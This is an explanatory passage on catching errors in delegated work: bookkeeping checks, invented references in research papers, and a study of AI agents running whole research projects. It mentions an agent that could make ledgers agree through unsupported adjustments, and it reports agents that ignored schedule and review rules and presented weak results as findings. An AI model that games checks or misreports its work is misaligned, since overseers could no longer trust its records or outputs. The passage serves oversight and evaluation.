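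Recalculation repeats the arithmetic in each entry. Reconciliation compares the firm's ledger with a record that someone else keeps, such as a supplier's monthly statement. Each method catches different errors:

| Error | Control totals | Recalculation | Reconciliation with supplier statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing invoice | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Invoice entered twice | Caught | Missed | Caught |
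| Total of 1,404.00 instead of 1,440.00 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Haulier recorded as the supplier | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Repair recorded as new equipment | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the haulier case, the seller's statement lists an invoice that the ledger does not show under the seller's name. The last error escapes all three checks because the amount and the supplier are right. The books also balance, since double-entry bookkeeping only requires equal amounts on both sides of a transaction. To catch this error, an accountant has to know what the firm bought.

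Reconciliation also raises false alarms. A payment made on the last day of the month may not appear on the other side's statement until the following month, so someone has to explain each difference. An agent that does this work and can also change the ledger could make the records agree by entering an adjustment for the missing amount. The firm should require a supporting document for each adjustment and let only a person approve exceptions.

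In the receipts experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, 16.5% of the trained model's accepted receipts still had an error, but the experiment did not include control totals or reconciliation. To test those checks, a firm could let an agent enter a past quarter's invoices in a copy of its ledger, then compare the mistakes each check finds with those an accountant finds in a full review.

### Invented references in research

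Researchers can also look up references, but scholarly records are less complete than court records. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents a tool that searches three scholarly databases and returns a result within seconds. The paper cites an analysis of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, which found over 100 invented references in at least 53 papers, or about 1.3% of the total. Each of the affected papers had passed at least three reviewers.

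The databases used to check references contain errors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found invented references in about 300 papers from computational linguistics conferences, gives two examples. Semantic Scholar listed a real paper under a shortened title, so a search for the full title could wrongly flag it as invented. Google Scholar listed a paper that does not exist, so a search there would wrongly confirm it. A writer can also copy a false entry from a database without using AI.

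In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on documents with invented references. The tools often gave useful warnings but sometimes misread the references or relied on databases that did not cover the source.

For this reason, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked unmatched references further before counting any as invented. It started with 904 that appeared to cite publications on computing education and removed those that a second database could confirm. People then searched for the rest on publishers' pages and elsewhere. They counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed and it contained information they could show to be false. This rule protects authors whose references are only incomplete, but it probably misses some invented ones.

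A reference that passes every lookup may still not support the sentence that cites it. As in law, somebody has to read the source.

### Research that ran but did not answer the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined agents that carried out whole projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

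The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for data in tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents began with ideas close to those of the human researchers. They then rejected those ideas based on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Checking that the code worked could not reveal this, so someone had to judge whether the experiments were good enough to answer the question.

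A program could have caught some other failures. Both papers exceeded strict length limits. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for a review, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A harness could have measured each paper's length and rejected any that were too long, and it could have enforced the schedule, though neither control would have improved the ideas.

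The agents also had model judges review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the problems that the authors later found, and no review accepted a paper in dozens of rounds. The feedback was useful, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, so the problems weren't fixed. Because the judges never accepted a draft, these runs don't show whether the judges can recognise a good one or how many false alarms they would raise.

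Two papers are too few to estimate a general success rate. The authors also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex gave similar results, which makes it less likely that one model or harness caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the material for the project that is now public, so other experts can judge part of the work.

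Expert judgement is an uncertain test of quality even without such biases. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues avoided one cause of such disagreement by using reviewers who had spent months on the same question, but few people who delegate research will have such a reviewer.

### What a failed check means in each field

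The fields differ in how much a failed check proves, and therefore in what should happen next:

| Source of the right answer | What a mismatch means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Databases of court decisions | The case is probably invented if no official or commercial database has it | Block the filing until a lawyer finds the case |
| Accounts that must agree | There is an error or a difference in timing, but the mismatch may not show where | Hold the entry and trace the difference |
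| Scholarly databases | The reference may be invented, incomplete or missing from the database | Search by hand before accusing anyone |
| Expert judgement | A qualified person disagrees, and another might not | Ask for reasons, and a second opinion if the stakes are high |

A single job can need more than one kind of check. A consultant's report may cite court decisions, academic papers and a client's accounts, then make recommendations that only an expert can assess.

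The fields also differ in who has a reason to look for errors. In court, an opponent gains by finding a false citation, and a judge may check it too. Deloitte's report faced no such opponent, and it was public for weeks before an academic's concerns reached the press. Law may have so many more known cases partly because more people there look for errors.
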